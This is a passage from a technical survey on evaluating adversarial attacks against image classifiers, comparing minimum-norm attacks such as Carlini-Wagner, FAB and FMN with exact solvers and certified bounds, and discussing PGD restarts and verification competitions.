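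This repetition makes the attack slow. Each step takes one forward and one backward pass. The steps need no clipping because the attack writes each pixel as $\tfrac12(\tanh(w_i) + 1)$ and searches over $w_i$, which can take any value. When Carlini and Wagner compared versions of the attack, they tried 20 values of $c$ with 10,000 steps each, or 200,000 steps per image and target class. They report that their attacks are typically 10 to 100 times slower than the earlier ones for $L_2$ and $L_\infty$. But their mean $L_2$ change was smaller than DeepFool's, at 1.36 compared with 2.11 on digits and 0.17 compared with 0.85 on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs.

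The choice of margin matters because a single $c$ has to work for the whole search. Margins computed from probabilities instead of logits are almost flat around a confidently classified image, so the search needs a very large $c$ to leave that region. The same $c$ is far too large near the boundary.

Even with a good $c$, gradient descent can miss the closest adversarial input. In the example with the ReLU unit, the penalised sum is lowest at the closest adversarial input for every $c$ above 0.7. Gradient descent from the original input never reaches that point, because the gradient with respect to $v$ is zero along its path. It moves along the $u$ axis to $u = c/2$, where the gradients of the distance and the penalty cancel. As $c$ increases, it first causes an error at $c = 4$, at the same point $(2, 0)$ that DeepFool found, so the binary search would return 4 as the smallest weight that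 works. Carlini and Wagner reduce this risk by also starting from random points near the image, no farther from it than the best adversarial input so far.

Rounding creates a smaller problem. Real images store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, and the attack's changes can be so small that rounding undoes them. When that happened, Carlini and Wagner adjusted one pixel value at a time until the classifier made the error again, and this always worked.

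The $L_\infty$ norm depends only on the largest change, so a penalty on it shrinks that change while the next largest grows, and the search oscillates between them. The $L_\infty$ attack instead penalises every change above a cap, lowers the cap by 10% once all the changes are below it, and stops when it can't get them below. The $L_0$ norm has no useful gradient, so the $L_0$ attack runs the $L_2$ version, freezes the pixel that contributes least to the error, and repeats until the $L_2$ version fails. Every pixel in the final set seems necessary, but a quite different set could still be smaller.

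The σ-zero attack, which Cinà, Villani and colleagues published in 2024, replaces the $L_0$ count with a smooth approximation. Each coordinate of the change contributes $v_i^2/(v_i^2 + \sigma)$ instead of 0 or 1. With $\sigma = 0.001$, a change of 0.2 counts as 0.98 and a change of 0.01 as 0.09, so gradient descent can identify coordinates that can be dropped with little effect. After each step, the attack sets to zero any coordinate of the change that is smaller in magnitude than a threshold. It raises the threshold while the classifier is wrong and lowers it while the classifier is right. The smooth count is still not convex, so this search can also settle on the wrong set of pixels.

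### Walking along the boundary

The closest adversarial input lies on the boundary, so an attack can go to the boundary first and search there. The attack in *Accurate, reliable and fast robustness evaluation* (Brendel, Rauber and colleagues, 2019) starts from an input that is already adversarial but may be very far from the original image. In the paper's experiments, this starting point was the nearest other image that the model put in a different class. A binary search of up to ten steps between the two images finds a point on the boundary, and the attack then moves along the boundary towards the original.

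At each step, the attack computes the gradient of the margin and uses it to approximate the nearby boundary as a flat surface perpendicular to the gradient. It then solves a small optimisation problem to find the step that ends closest to the original image while staying on this surface, keeping the pixels in range and being shorter than a set radius. This limit on step length, known as a trust region, is needed because the flat approximation holds only nearby. An advantage of working near the boundary is that a network's gradients are more likely to be informative there than around an image it classifies with great confidence.

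Brendel and colleagues tested this on 1,000 images per model, with five repetitions and up to 96 settings for each rival attack. On the digits model that Mądry and colleagues trained on attacked inputs, their attack's median $L_2$ change was 1.15, compared with 3.24 for the Carlini and Wagner attack. On the corresponding CIFAR-10 model, the medians were 0.72 and 0.75. The gap is much larger on the digits model, which suggests that some property of that model misleads searches starting from the original image, more than it suggests that the penalty method is poor everywhere.

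The walk's result depends on where it starts. In the ReLU example, a start at $(0, 3)$ leads to the boundary at $(0, 1.17)$ and then along it to the closest point. A start at $(3, 0)$ is just as far from the original, but it leads to $(2, 0)$, where every short step along the boundary increases the distance. The adversarial region can also be in separate pieces. The earlier classifier of single numbers was right at 0.5 and wrong from 0.10 to 0.35 and from 0.60 to 0.62. A walk that starts at 0.2 ends at 0.35 and cannot reach 0.60, which is closer to 0.5.

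Other attacks start from the original input and move to the decision boundary. In *Walking on the Edge*, Zhang, Avrithis and colleagues (2019) describe an attack that reaches the boundary quickly, then moves along it to reduce the size of the change. They argue that speed deserves as much attention as the size of the change, because an iterative attack can always improve with more time and adversarial training needs fast attacks.

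The Fast Adaptive Boundary attack (FAB), introduced by Croce and Hein (2019) in *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack*, improves on DeepFool. At each step it linearises the network and finds two points on the linear model's boundary, the one nearest to the current point and the one nearest to the original input. It then moves to a weighted average of the two. The second point gets at most 10% of the weight in most of the paper's experiments, because the linear model is only accurate near the current point. Once the classifier makes an error, FAB moves a tenth of the way back towards the original and continues from there, so that it keeps crossing the boundary at smaller distances from the original. At the end, it uses three more forward passes to move the best result closer to the original along the line between them. FAB also accounts for the pixel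 limits when it solves for the nearest boundary point, whereas DeepFool clips to them afterwards.

In the ReLU example, FAB's first attempt also gets stuck at $(2, 0)$. For a restart, it picks a random point at half the best distance so far, which could be $(0, 1)$. A DeepFool step from there would land at distance 1.151 from the original. If we ignore a small overshoot that the real attack adds, FAB lands at 1.143, then at 1.131 after its step back, and further steps move it toward 1.107. The search needed the random restart to reach the right stretch of the boundary, where the weighted average then improved the result.

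Each iteration of FAB takes two forward passes and one backward pass, plus the time to find the boundary points, which grows slightly faster than the number of pixels. But like DeepFool, FAB needs gradients for all the classes, which takes a lot of computation with the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, a large photograph collection. For models with this many classes, Croce and Hein use a version that considers one likely wrong class at a time.

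FAB has no step size to tune, and badly scaled logits don't cause gradient masking for it, because a constant factor in the logits cancels in the linear formula. On one CIFAR-10 model with badly scaled logits, a standard gradient attack left robust accuracy at 90.2%. Rescaling the logits and using a better step size lowered it to 2.5%, while FAB lowered it to 0.3% without rescaling.

### Searching over the budget

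A fixed-budget attack can also find small changes if the evaluator bisects over $\varepsilon$ to find the smallest value at which the attack succeeds, as AttackBench does. The usual choice is projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes steps that increase the loss and moves back to the nearest point in the $\varepsilon$-ball around the original input whenever a step leaves it. Each step requires a forward and a backward pass, so ten rounds of bisection with 100 steps each require 1,000 forward and 1,000 backward passes.

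Bisection assumes that an attack that succeeds at one budget also succeeds at every larger one. A larger budget still allows any adversarial input that a smaller one did, but the attack may no longer find it. For example, an attack on the earlier classifier of single numbers might always move exactly $\varepsilon$ to the right of 0.5. It lands in the misclassified interval from 0.60 to 0.62 only if $\varepsilon$ is between 0.10 and 0.12. Bisection between 0 and 0.4 tests 0.2, fails, moves up to 0.3, fails again and ends without finding an error. A scan upwards from zero in steps of 0.01 would have found it. Real single-step attacks also behave this way. On some datasets, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues could not get FGSM to fool a network on every image, however large they made $\varepsilon$.

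Attacks that take many small steps have less of this problem. Carlini and Wagner searched for the smallest $\varepsilon$ at which an iterative version of FGSM succeeded. For the easiest target class on CIFAR-10, it needed a mean $L_\infty$ change of 0.0078, compared with 0.0092 for their own $L_\infty$ attack. Their attack did slightly better on digits, with 0.13 compared with 0.14. So a fixed-budget attack with a careful search over $\varepsilon$ can match one designed to find the smallest change.

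The main drawback of PGD is that it has to be run again for each budget. On 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, with 100 restarts for each attack, Croce and Hein took 31,900 seconds to run PGD at five budgets and 12,093 seconds to run FAB once, which covers every budget. They point out that PGD could take less time if the larger budgets were skipped for images on which it had already succeeded at a smaller one.

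Another way to avoid the reruns is to change $\varepsilon$ after every gradient step. *Decoupling Direction and Norm for Efficient Gradient-Based L2 Adversarial Attacks and Defenses* (Rony, Hafemann and colleagues, 2018) introduces an attack called DDN, which takes a step that increases the loss and then rescales the whole change to length $\varepsilon$. It then decreases $\varepsilon$ if the classifier is now wrong and increases it if the classifier is right. The gradient therefore sets only the direction of the change, and there is no weight $c$ to search for. Rony and colleagues report that as few as 100 iterations produce $L_2$ changes comparable in size to those from the best attacks at the time.

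Pintor, Roli and colleagues (2021) say in *Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints* that forcing the change to have exactly length $\varepsilon$ works badly in other norms. Their attack, FMN, shortens the change only when it exceeds $\varepsilon$, and works for $L_0$, $L_1$, $L_2$ and $L_\infty$. Until the classifier first makes an error, FMN uses the linear formula, setting $\varepsilon$ to the current size of the change plus the margin divided by the dual norm of the gradient. After that, it multiplies $\varepsilon$ by $1 - \gamma$ when the classifier is wrong and by $1 + \gamma$ when it is right. The factor $\gamma$ starts at 0.05 or 0.3 and decays to 0.0001, so the steps in $\varepsilon$ shrink as the attack moves back and forth across the boundary. For $L_0$, the attack keeps only the $\varepsilon$ largest coordinates of the change.

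Each step of FMN needs one forward and one backward pass, and doesn't require solving a difficult inner optimization problem. On an undefended digit classifier, Pintor and colleagues measured 4.25 milliseconds per query for FMN in $L_\infty$, compared with 10.85 for FAB and 14.26 for the attack by Brendel and colleagues. In $L_2$, where the inner problem is easier, the Brendel attack was as fast as FMN.

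FMN is still a local search. It stops at a boundary point where the gradients of the margin and the norm point in opposite directions, such as $(2, 0)$ in the ReLU example. When FMN starts from the original input in that example, the linear formula sets $\varepsilon$ to exactly 2 and every later step stays on the $u$ axis. To avoid this, FMN can also start from a distant adversarial input.

Pintor and colleagues compared the attacks on 1,000 images per model. They ran each attack 10 to 16 times per image with different settings or starting points, using at least 1,000 forward passes per run, and kept the best result. On the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 model of Mądry and colleagues, the median $L_1$ change was 3.04 for FMN, 3.75 for the Brendel attack and 4.79 for FAB. The median $L_2$ change was between 0.61 and 0.67 for five attacks, so these performed about equally well in $L_2$ on that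 model, even though several of them search in quite different ways.

The attacks agreed much less on a digits model trained to have provable guarantees, where the median $L_2$ change was 0.79 for DDN, 0.94 for FMN, 1.61 for the Brendel attack and 2.97 for FAB. Pintor and colleagues suggest that such models have noisy gradients and flat regions around the original images, which hinder the attacks' first steps. The attack in the ReLU example fails for a similar reason, because the function is completely flat in the useful direction at the start.

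The results also depend heavily on tuning. On the adversarially trained digit classifier of Mądry and colleagues, FAB's median $L_1$ change was 3.08 with the best run for each image, but 225.7 with one configuration for all images. For FMN, the corresponding medians were 2.95 and 4.18.

### Solving inside the linear regions

A ReLU unit is linear as long as it stays on or stays off, so a ReLU network is linear on each region of inputs where the same units are on. Each region has flat faces. Croce and Hein (2018), in *A randomized gradient-free attack on ReLU networks*, use this structure to search without following gradients. Within one region, finding the closest point where a wrong class scores as high as the correct one is a convex problem, so any local minimum is also a global minimum. A standard solver finds the exact answer or establishes that the region contains no such point.

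The robust distance is the smallest distance found across all the regions. The ReLU example has only two regions. The closest boundary point is 2 away in the region where the unit is off and 1.107 away in the other, so the robust distance is 1.107. In a real network, the number of regions grows exponentially with depth, and there are too many to check them all.

Croce and Hein choose regions at random. Their attack starts from DeepFool's result, draws random points and solves the problem in the region containing each one. It searches sometimes near the best adversarial input so far and sometimes near others up to 1.5 times as far from the original image, in case a closer one lies near those. With their settings, it searches at most 1,531 regions per image. A random point is more likely to fall in a larger region, so the attack can easily miss a very close adversarial input in a tiny region.

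The first version of the attack could handle networks with about 10,000 neurons. *Scaling up the randomized gradient-free adversarial attack reveals overestimation of robustness* (Croce, Rauber and Hein, 2019) extended it to 2.8 million neurons with a solver that runs on graphics processors and is about a thousand times faster. The new version stops searching a region once a lower bound shows that the region can't improve on the best result, and it skips regions it has already visited. It still needs a lot of computation, because it samples 400 or 500 regions from each starting point and runs up to 500 solver steps on each, and each step takes a few passes through the network.

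The region attack helped most where gradients were misleading. Croce and colleagues attacked 500 digits with $L_2$ changes of up to 2, on a model trained to resist $L_\infty$ changes. The Carlini and Wagner attack left robust accuracy at 64% or higher, even with up to 100,000 iterations. PGD reduced it to 53.6% with 10,000 random restarts, and the region attack reduced it to 3.2%. On CIFAR-10, however, the Carlini and Wagner attack did slightly better on average than the region attack.

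Sampling more regions can keep improving the result for a long time. On one digits network, the first version of the region attack returned clearly larger changes than the Carlini and Wagner attack for 79 of 1,000 images. Croce and Hein reran it repeatedly on those images, starting each run from the previous result. By the seventh run, it had found a smaller change than the Carlini and Wagner attack on 24 of the 79, and the average size of the changes was still slowly decreasing.

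## Checking an attack against the true nearest adversarial input

An exact solver computes the distance from an input to its nearest adversarial input (the robust distance) and proves that none is closer. Comparing this distance with the one an attack finds gives the attack's true error. Comparing attacks only with each other doesn't give this error. Exact solvers are too slow for most large networks, but even a partial proof bounds how far an attack's result can be from the optimum.

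### How a solver covers every case

A ReLU network is linear once we fix which of its units are on. Checking whether a wrong class can score as high as the correct one within an $L_1$ or $L_\infty$ ball is then a linear program, which standard software solves quickly. The region attack of Croce and Hein samples the on/off patterns at random, but an exact solver has to account for all of them, so if it finds no misclassified input in the ball, none exists.

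For the earlier classifier with margin $2 - u - 3\max(0, v - 0.5)$ and original input $(0, 0)$, now using the $L_\infty$ norm, we can check for an adversarial input within $\varepsilon$ by finding the lowest margin with the unit off and with it on. At $\varepsilon = 1$, the margin with the unit off is $2 - u$, which is at least 1. With the unit on, the margin is $3.5 - u - 3v$, which falls to $-0.5$ at $(1, 1)$, so that point is adversarial. At $\varepsilon = 0.75$, the lowest margin is 1.25 with the unit off and 0.5 with it on, which proves that no adversarial input exists within that distance.

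With $k$ units there can be $2^k$ cases. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, reduce the number by first computing a lower limit $\ell$ and an upper limit $h$ for each unit's input $z$ over the whole permitted set. If $\ell \ge 0$ the unit is always on, and if $h \le 0$ it is always off. Only the remaining units need a case split. Each of them gets a variable $a$ that must be 0 or 1, with these constraints on the unit's output $y$:

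$$y \ge z, \qquad y \ge 0, \qquad y \le h\,a, \qquad y \le z - \ell\,(1 - a).$$

Setting $a = 0$ forces $y = 0$, and setting $a = 1$ forces $y = z$. The result is a mixed-integer linear program, in which everything is linear except the requirement that some variables be whole numbers.

The solver starts by letting each $a$ take any value between 0 and 1. This allows some outputs that the real network can't produce, so if this looser problem contains no error, the solver has ruled out all the cases at once. Otherwise it fixes one of the variables at 0 and then at 1, and repeats the check on each half. This procedure is called branch and bound.

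Tight limits on $z$ make the solver much faster. On one digit classifier with 4,804 units, Tjeng and colleagues' solver took 3.5 seconds per image on average, and more than 95% of the images needed no case split. Replacing $\ell$ and $h$ with a symmetric range around zero raised the average to 4,598 seconds.

A binary search over the radius turns these yes-or-no answers into a distance. It starts with an interval from 0 to the distance an attack has achieved. In the example, a DeepFool step gives 2 in $L_\infty$ as well. The solver then tests 1, 0.5, 0.75 and 0.875 and gets yes, no, no and yes, so the robust distance is above 0.75 and at most 0.875. The exact distance is 0.875, so DeepFool's change is 2.3 times as large as necessary. Shrinking the interval from width $D$ to width $\tau$ takes about $\log_2(D/\tau)$ tests. Tjeng and colleagues can also have the solver minimise the size of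 the change directly, without a search.

*Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification* (Marro and Lombardi, 2023) shows that proving no adversarial input exists is coNP-complete for ReLU networks, so the time can grow exponentially in the worst case. In practice, the number of undecided units, which need a case split, matters more than the total number. Tjeng and colleagues tested two digit classifiers with the same 4,804 units. The one trained for provable robustness had 121 undecided units per image on average, while the one trained on attacked inputs had 546 and took 39 times as long. A CIFAR-10 network with 107,496 units, also trained for provable robustness, took 15 seconds per image, while a digit classifier with 500 units took 312 seconds and reached the 20-minute time limit on 16% of the images. Larger perturbation budgets also leave more units undecided.

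### Measured gaps on small networks

Carlini, Katz and colleagues (2017), in *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples*, used an exact solver called Reluplex to test the Carlini and Wagner attack. Their digit classifier was tiny, with 20,000 weights and 24 hidden units in each layer, although it was still 97% accurate. They tested an ordinary version and an adversarially trained one on ten images, with each of the nine wrong digits as a target, which gave 90 runs per network and norm. The binary search started from the attack's own result and stopped when the interval was narrower than 0.001. Many runs hit the time limit first. For the runs that finished, the mean distances were:

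| Network and norm | Runs finished | Attack | Exact | Mean reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, $L_\infty$ | 38 of 90 | 0.042 | 0.038 | 11.6% |
| Adversarially trained, $L_\infty$ | 81 of 90 | 0.211 | 0.193 | 11.6% |
| Ordinary, $L_1$ | 6 of 90 | 1.94 | 1.73 | 34.9% |
| Adversarially trained, $L_1$ | 64 of 90 | 6.44 | 6.36 | 6.3% |

Carlini and colleagues set aside the third row because so few of its runs finished. They conclude that the attack is often within 6.6% to 13% of optimal, although their results section gives 6.2% and 11.6%. The two pairs agree if 6.2% and 11.6% are percentages of the attack's distance, and 6.6% and 13% are percentages of the optimal distance. For example, if an attack finds a change of size 1 when the smallest adversarial change has size 0.884, the difference is 11.6% of the attack's change and 13.1% of the smallest one.

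The size of the gap also depends on how it is averaged. In the last row, the mean distances differ by only about 1%, but the mean of the individual reductions is 6.3%, so the relative gaps must be larger where the distances are small. These gaps would barely change a score based on total distance, such as the area under the robustness curve.

The finished runs, which gave exact answers, were mostly the cases that were easiest to attack, so they are not a random sample. On the ordinary network in $L_\infty$, the attack's mean distance was 0.042 on the finished runs and 0.063 on all 90, which implies a mean of about 0.078 on the unfinished ones.

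In many individual cases, the smallest possible change was 30% or 40% smaller than the one the attack found, and when the attack did badly on one target digit, it often did badly on others. On one image of a 9, the smallest changes were 21% to 47% smaller than the attack's. Gradient descent had initially moved away from the closest adversarial input and settled in a worse local minimum. When Carlini and colleagues first took a small step towards the closest adversarial input, gradient descent converged to it. Small random steps did not help much, so a few extra restarts near the original image would probably not fix these failures.

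Exact distances can also show whether a defence works or only defeats the attack. On the 35 $L_\infty$ runs that finished for both networks, adversarial training increased the mean robust distance from 0.039 to 0.165, a factor of 4.2. The attack's error was about 12% on both networks, so its distances would have given nearly the same factor. But the robust distance fell on 7 of the 35 runs, by 12.8% on average, which the overall mean doesn't show.

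Marro and Lombardi ran a much larger comparison on about 2,250 test images each from the digits and CIFAR-10. They trained 18 networks with roughly 2,000 to 80,000 parameters and used Tjeng and colleagues' solver to find exact $L_\infty$ distances. For each image, they compared the exact distance with the best result from a pool of seven methods, including PGD, DeepFool, the Carlini and Wagner attack, the Brendel attack and plain random noise. The pool's distances were on average 4.1% too large on digits and 2.2% too large on CIFAR-10. On 98% of the CIFAR-10 images, the error was less than 1/255, the smallest step in an ordinary image file. AttackBench's reference attack is also the best of a pool, so these results are some evidence that such a reference can come close to the exact distance on small networks.

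More computation made little difference. Faster settings took about eight hours on a desktop computer and gave errors of 4.7% and 2.0%. The slower settings and the exact solver together took around 45,000 core-hours.

The errors were also so regular that a straight line fitted to the attack distances predicted the exact ones with an average $R^2$ above 0.99. Marro and Lombardi point out that an attack that always overestimates by 10% is as useful as an exact solver for estimating distances, because one can correct the result. However, a corrected distance is no longer a guaranteed upper bound, and the right correction is only known for networks similar to those whose exact distances have been computed.

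These averages leave out 12% of the digits and 16% of the CIFAR-10 cases, where the solver did not reach an optimum. The networks were also poor classifiers by current standards, with accuracies between 32% and 56% on CIFAR-10. Marro and Lombardi published all the exact and approximate adversarial inputs as a dataset called UG100, so anyone can test a new attack on the same images and networks and compare the distances without running a solver.

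### The finding rate at a fixed budget

The finding rate is the equivalent of the distance error for a fixed-budget attack. It is the share of inputs on which the attack finds an adversarial input, counting only inputs whose permitted set contains one. We can calculate it for several networks from the results of Tjeng and colleagues, because their solver determined whether the permitted set of each image in the digit test set contained an adversarial input. The table compares PGD with the exact answer on four networks of the same design, each trained for provable robustness at its own $L_\infty$ budget.

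| Budget $\varepsilon$ | Wrong before any change | Wrong under PGD | Wrong under exact solver | Finding rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.89% | 4.11% | 4.38% | 89% |
| 0.2 | 4.23% | 9.54% | 10.68% | 82% |
| 0.3 | 11.40% | 22.70% | 25.79% | 79% |
| 0.4 | 26.13% | 39.22% | 48.98% | 57% |

The finding rate excludes images that the network misclassifies before any change, since the attack didn't cause those errors. In the first row it is $(4.11 - 1.89)/(4.38 - 1.89)$, or 89%. Counting the original mistakes would raise it to 94%, and would raise the last row's rate from 57% to 80%. An evaluator using PGD would have reported a robust accuracy of 60.8% for the last row, when the true figure was 51.0%.

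PGD mostly failed on images whose robust distance was only slightly below $\varepsilon$. Tjeng and colleagues explain that PGD succeeds when it starts in a part of the ball from which the gradient leads to an error, and this part tends to be small when only the outer edge of the ball contains errors. They used one random start per image, so PGD might succeed on the missed images with more starts. They also warn that someone could train a network to have errors only near the edge of the ball, so that it appears robust when tested with PGD but isn't.

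### Limiting the error without an exact answer

A verifier is a program that tries to prove that no adversarial input exists within a given radius. A complete verifier always reaches a definite answer if it has enough time, while an incomplete one may stop without an answer. Both can provide a certified lower bound on the robust distance, and the distance to any adversarial input an attack finds is an upper bound.

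Suppose an attack finds a change of size 0.050 and a verifier certifies a radius of 0.040. The robust distance lies between these values, so the attack's change is at most 25% too large ($0.050/0.040 = 1.25$). It may also be optimal, in which case the whole gap comes from the verifier's radius being too small. If a second attack finds a change of size 0.046, the first change is at least 8.7% too large and the second is at most 15% too large.

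At a fixed $\varepsilon$, the calculation uses counts. Of 1,000 inputs that the classifier gets right, suppose an attack breaks 430 and a verifier certifies 520. The other 50 are undecided. If all 50 contain adversarial inputs, robust accuracy is 52%, and if none do, it is 57%. The number of inputs that an attack could break is therefore between 430 and 480, and the finding rate is at least $430/480$, or about 90%. In general, if the attack breaks $b$ of $N$ inputs and the verifier certifies $c$, then

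$$\frac{c}{N} \le \text{robust accuracy} \le 1 - \frac{b}{N}, \qquad \text{finding rate} \ge \frac{b}{N - c}.$$

If another method breaks 20 of the undecided inputs, the first attack's finding rate can be at most $430/450$, or 96%.

These limits are closer together when fewer inputs are undecided. On the adversarially trained network with 546 undecided units per image, Tjeng and colleagues' results put PGD's finding rate between 50% and 97%. On their 500-unit network, the limits are 28% and 72%. This interval is also wide, but its upper limit shows that PGD missed more than a quarter of the images it could have broken.

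Certificates from several verifiers can be pooled, just like successes from several attacks. On the 500-unit network, an older verifier had certified 372 images on which Tjeng and colleagues' solver ran out of time. Counting these images as certified raises the lower limit on PGD's finding rate from 28% to 32%.

All of this requires a proven bound, and some popular "lower bounds" are only estimates. The CLEVER score measures gradients at random points around an input, uses statistics to estimate the steepest gradient nearby, and derives a distance within which the label shouldn't change. *A Practical Approach to Evaluating the Adversarial Distance for Machine Learning Classifiers* (Siedel, Gupta and Morozov, 2024) compared the score with attacks on 500 CIFAR-10 images. In $L_2$, even with the sampling that used the most computation, the score was larger than the distance of a known adversarial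 input for 14% to 17% of the images, depending on the network. With the sampling that used the least, this share reached 37%. On one network in $L_\infty$, the mean score was 0.0128 and the mean attack distance was 0.0102, about 20% smaller, which would be impossible if the score were a certified lower bound.

### Loose bounds and rounding

A loose certified bound makes a good attack look possibly bad. Consider a classifier of one number $x$ with margin

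$$1.5 - \max(0, x) - \max(0, -x)$$

and original input 0. The two units add up to $|x|$, so the robust distance is 1.5. The fastest way to bound a network's output is interval arithmetic, which works out a separate range for each unit. Within radius $\varepsilon$, each unit outputs at most $\varepsilon$, so the margin is at least $1.5 - 2\varepsilon$, and the method certifies only radii below 0.75. It has allowed for both units being on at once, which can't happen because $x$ can't be both positive and negative. An attack that returns 1.5 is perfect, but this bound leaves open that its change is up to 100% too large.

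Gaps of this size occur in real networks. On two small digit classifiers with ordinary training, Tjeng and colleagues found that the best certified $L_\infty$ bound from incomplete verifiers was less than half the true distance. Such verifiers do better on networks trained to suit them, but they can still distort the comparison. For the network in the first row of the finding-rate table, the best earlier certificates gave an upper bound of 5.82% on the error, while the exact value was 4.38%. Those certificates would have shown only that PGD's finding rate was at least 56%, when the true rate was 89%.

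Rounding causes a different problem. A proof usually treats the network as an exact mathematical function, but the deployed network computes with limited precision. Since the closest adversarial input lies on a class boundary, the solver may return a point that the deployed network still classifies correctly, or certify a radius within which the deployed network makes an error.

Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, show that the second problem can be severe. They built networks that detect details of the machine they run on, such as the order and precision of its arithmetic, and change their behavior accordingly. These networks misled every verifier they tested. Such networks have to be built deliberately, so the result is little evidence of how often rounding invalidates a proof for an ordinary classifier. But an evaluator can't ignore the problem when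 the network comes from someone who benefits from its being certified.

In earlier years, the annual neural network verification competition, VNN-COMP, accepted an adversarial input even if it broke the rules by a small tolerance. As Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) explain in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, one tool could therefore correctly prove that no adversarial input existed while another "found" one slightly outside the permitted set. Since 2026, the input has to satisfy the original limits exactly, and the organisers run the network on it in one fixed software environment. If the output counts as an error only when a tolerance of 0.0001 is allowed, the tool that submitted the input keeps its points, but the result doesn't count against a tool that claimed a proof.

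In the experiment by Carlini and colleagues, the search precision of 0.001 was about 2.6% of the mean exact distance on the ordinary network in $L_\infty$. That is small compared with a gap of 11.6%, but it would hide the 2% errors that Marro and Lombardi measured. An evaluator should run the actual network on every adversarial input, including the solver's, and shouldn't draw conclusions from gaps smaller than the solver's precision.

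### How far the results carry over to large networks

Verifiers can now attempt networks with millions of parameters. According to Ladner and colleagues, the 2026 competition included image classifiers with 2.5 to 3.8 million parameters and 100 or 200 classes, with a limit of 100 seconds per image. The largest network, VGG16, has 138 million parameters, but some of its tasks allow changes to only one pixel. The vision transformers, a newer type of image network that is harder to verify, had only 68,000 to 76,000 parameters. The designers had cut them to two or three layers, and the budget was only 1/255.

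These are the sizes of networks that tools were given, and a tool that runs out of time on a task scores nothing for it. Each task also covers only one fixed radius, whereas finding a robust distance by binary search requires results at several radii. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, describe how α,β-CROWN, the winner in both years, combines fast bounds on graphics processors with branch and bound. It uses mixed-integer programming only for smaller networks.

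For many larger classifiers, an evaluator therefore has to rely on intervals, and a basic method for computing them is easy to set up. SuperSimple, a 2026 competition entry, runs PGD first and, if that fails, tries to prove robustness with two standard bounding methods, without branch and bound. It came ninth of thirteen tools. Kaulen and colleagues note that the true answer to a competition task is generally unknown in advance. When two tools disagree about whether an adversarial input exists, the organisers accept the claim that one does only if the tool making it can produce a valid example.

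The percentages measured on small networks can't safely be assumed to hold for other networks. Both Carlini and colleagues and Marro and Lombardi limit their findings to the networks and data they tested, and the adversarially trained digit classifier of Mądry and colleagues is already a counterexample. The Brendel attack found smaller changes on it than the Carlini and Wagner attack did, so the Carlini and Wagner attack's median $L_2$ change was at least 2.8 times the median robust distance. That gap is far larger than the 6.6% to 13% measured on the tiny network in other norms.

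Exact comparisons may also be biased in favour of attacks. A solver finishes soonest when few units are undecided, meaning the network is nearly linear within the permitted set. Gradient attacks should also do well there, because the gradient at the original input stays roughly accurate across the set. If so, the 12% to 16% of cases that Marro and Lombardi had to leave out could be the ones where the attacks' errors are largest. Results from Carlini and colleagues give some reason to doubt this. Reluplex finished far more often on their adversarially trained network than on their ordinary one, but about as many units switched on or off between the original and adversarial inputs in both networks.

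The causes of an attack's failures on small networks are more likely to carry over to large ones than the percentages are. Neither local minima nor errors that lie just inside the budget are specific to small networks. An evaluator can train a small version of a large model with the same method and use exact answers to check whether an attack has these problems. If the attack fails on the small version, the evaluator has good reason to distrust it on the large one, but success on the small version is much weaker evidence that the attack works on the large one.

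## Finding an adversarial input whenever the permitted set contains one

An attack has the weak form of maximality if it finds an adversarial input whenever the permitted set contains one. The input doesn't have to be close to the original, so the usual approach is to fix the budget and search the ball for a point with a high loss. Such a search can miss errors for several reasons. Most produce symptoms that an evaluator can check for, and most have a known remedy.

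### Projected gradient descent

PGD, the most common fixed-budget attack, starts from a random point in the permitted set. It computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, takes a step of size $\alpha$ in the direction that raises the loss fastest, and moves back to the nearest permitted point if the step went too far. It repeats this for a set number of steps. In an $L_\infty$ ball, the steepest step changes every coordinate by the same amount, so each update is

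$$x_{t+1} = \Pi\big(x_t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(x_t, y))\big),$$

where $\Pi$ clips each coordinate to within $\varepsilon$ of its original value and to the valid range. In $L_2$, the step follows the gradient itself, scaled to length $\alpha$.

The earlier classifier with margin $2 - u - 3\max(0, v - 0.5)$ and original input $(0, 0)$ has adversarial inputs in the $L_\infty$ ball of radius 1, because its robust distance is 0.875. Suppose PGD lowers this margin with steps of 0.25, starting from $(-0.6, 0.6)$. The ReLU unit is active at that point, so both coordinates rise, to $(-0.35, 0.85)$ and then to $(-0.1, 1)$, where clipping stops $v$. Three more steps take $u$ to 0.65, where the margin is $-0.15$ and the classifier is wrong. With a limit of four steps, the attack would have failed, because the margin was still 0.1.

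The starting point matters even more. The unit is active only where $v > 0.5$, which is a quarter of the ball. If PGD starts anywhere else, the gradient with respect to $v$ is zero, so PGD only raises $u$ to 1, the margin stops at 1 and the attack fails. PGD therefore succeeds from a quarter of random starts, given enough steps, but never from the original input.

Restarting the attack makes use of this randomness. If one run succeeds with probability $p$, then at least one of $n$ independent runs succeeds with probability $1 - (1-p)^n$. With $p = 0.2$, at least one of ten runs succeeds with probability 0.89. With $p = 0.01$, it takes about 300 runs to have a 95% chance of success. If $p = 0$, restarts don't help.

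The average success rate of single runs doesn't show how much restarts will help, because $p$, the probability that one run succeeds, differs between inputs. Suppose one run breaks 20% of the inputs that have an adversarial input in their permitted set. If $p = 0.2$ for each of these inputs, ten runs should break about 89% of them. If $p = 1$ for a fifth of them and 0 for the rest, ten runs still break only 20%. When restarts stop breaking new inputs, the remaining ones may be robust, or this attack may be unable to break them.

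Using 20 restarts lowered the measured robust accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained digit classifier from 93.2% to 90.4% with 40 steps per run, and from 91.8% to 89.3% with 100 steps. Restarts can lower measured accuracy much more than extra steps do. *Using Pre-Training Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty* (2019) reports that increasing the steps to 100 lowered a CIFAR-10 model's robust accuracy only from 57.4% to 57.2%. An outside evaluator who added 1,000 restarts got 52.9%, but on a subset of 1,000 images, so chance may explain part of the difference.

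### Is PGD the strongest gradient-based attack?

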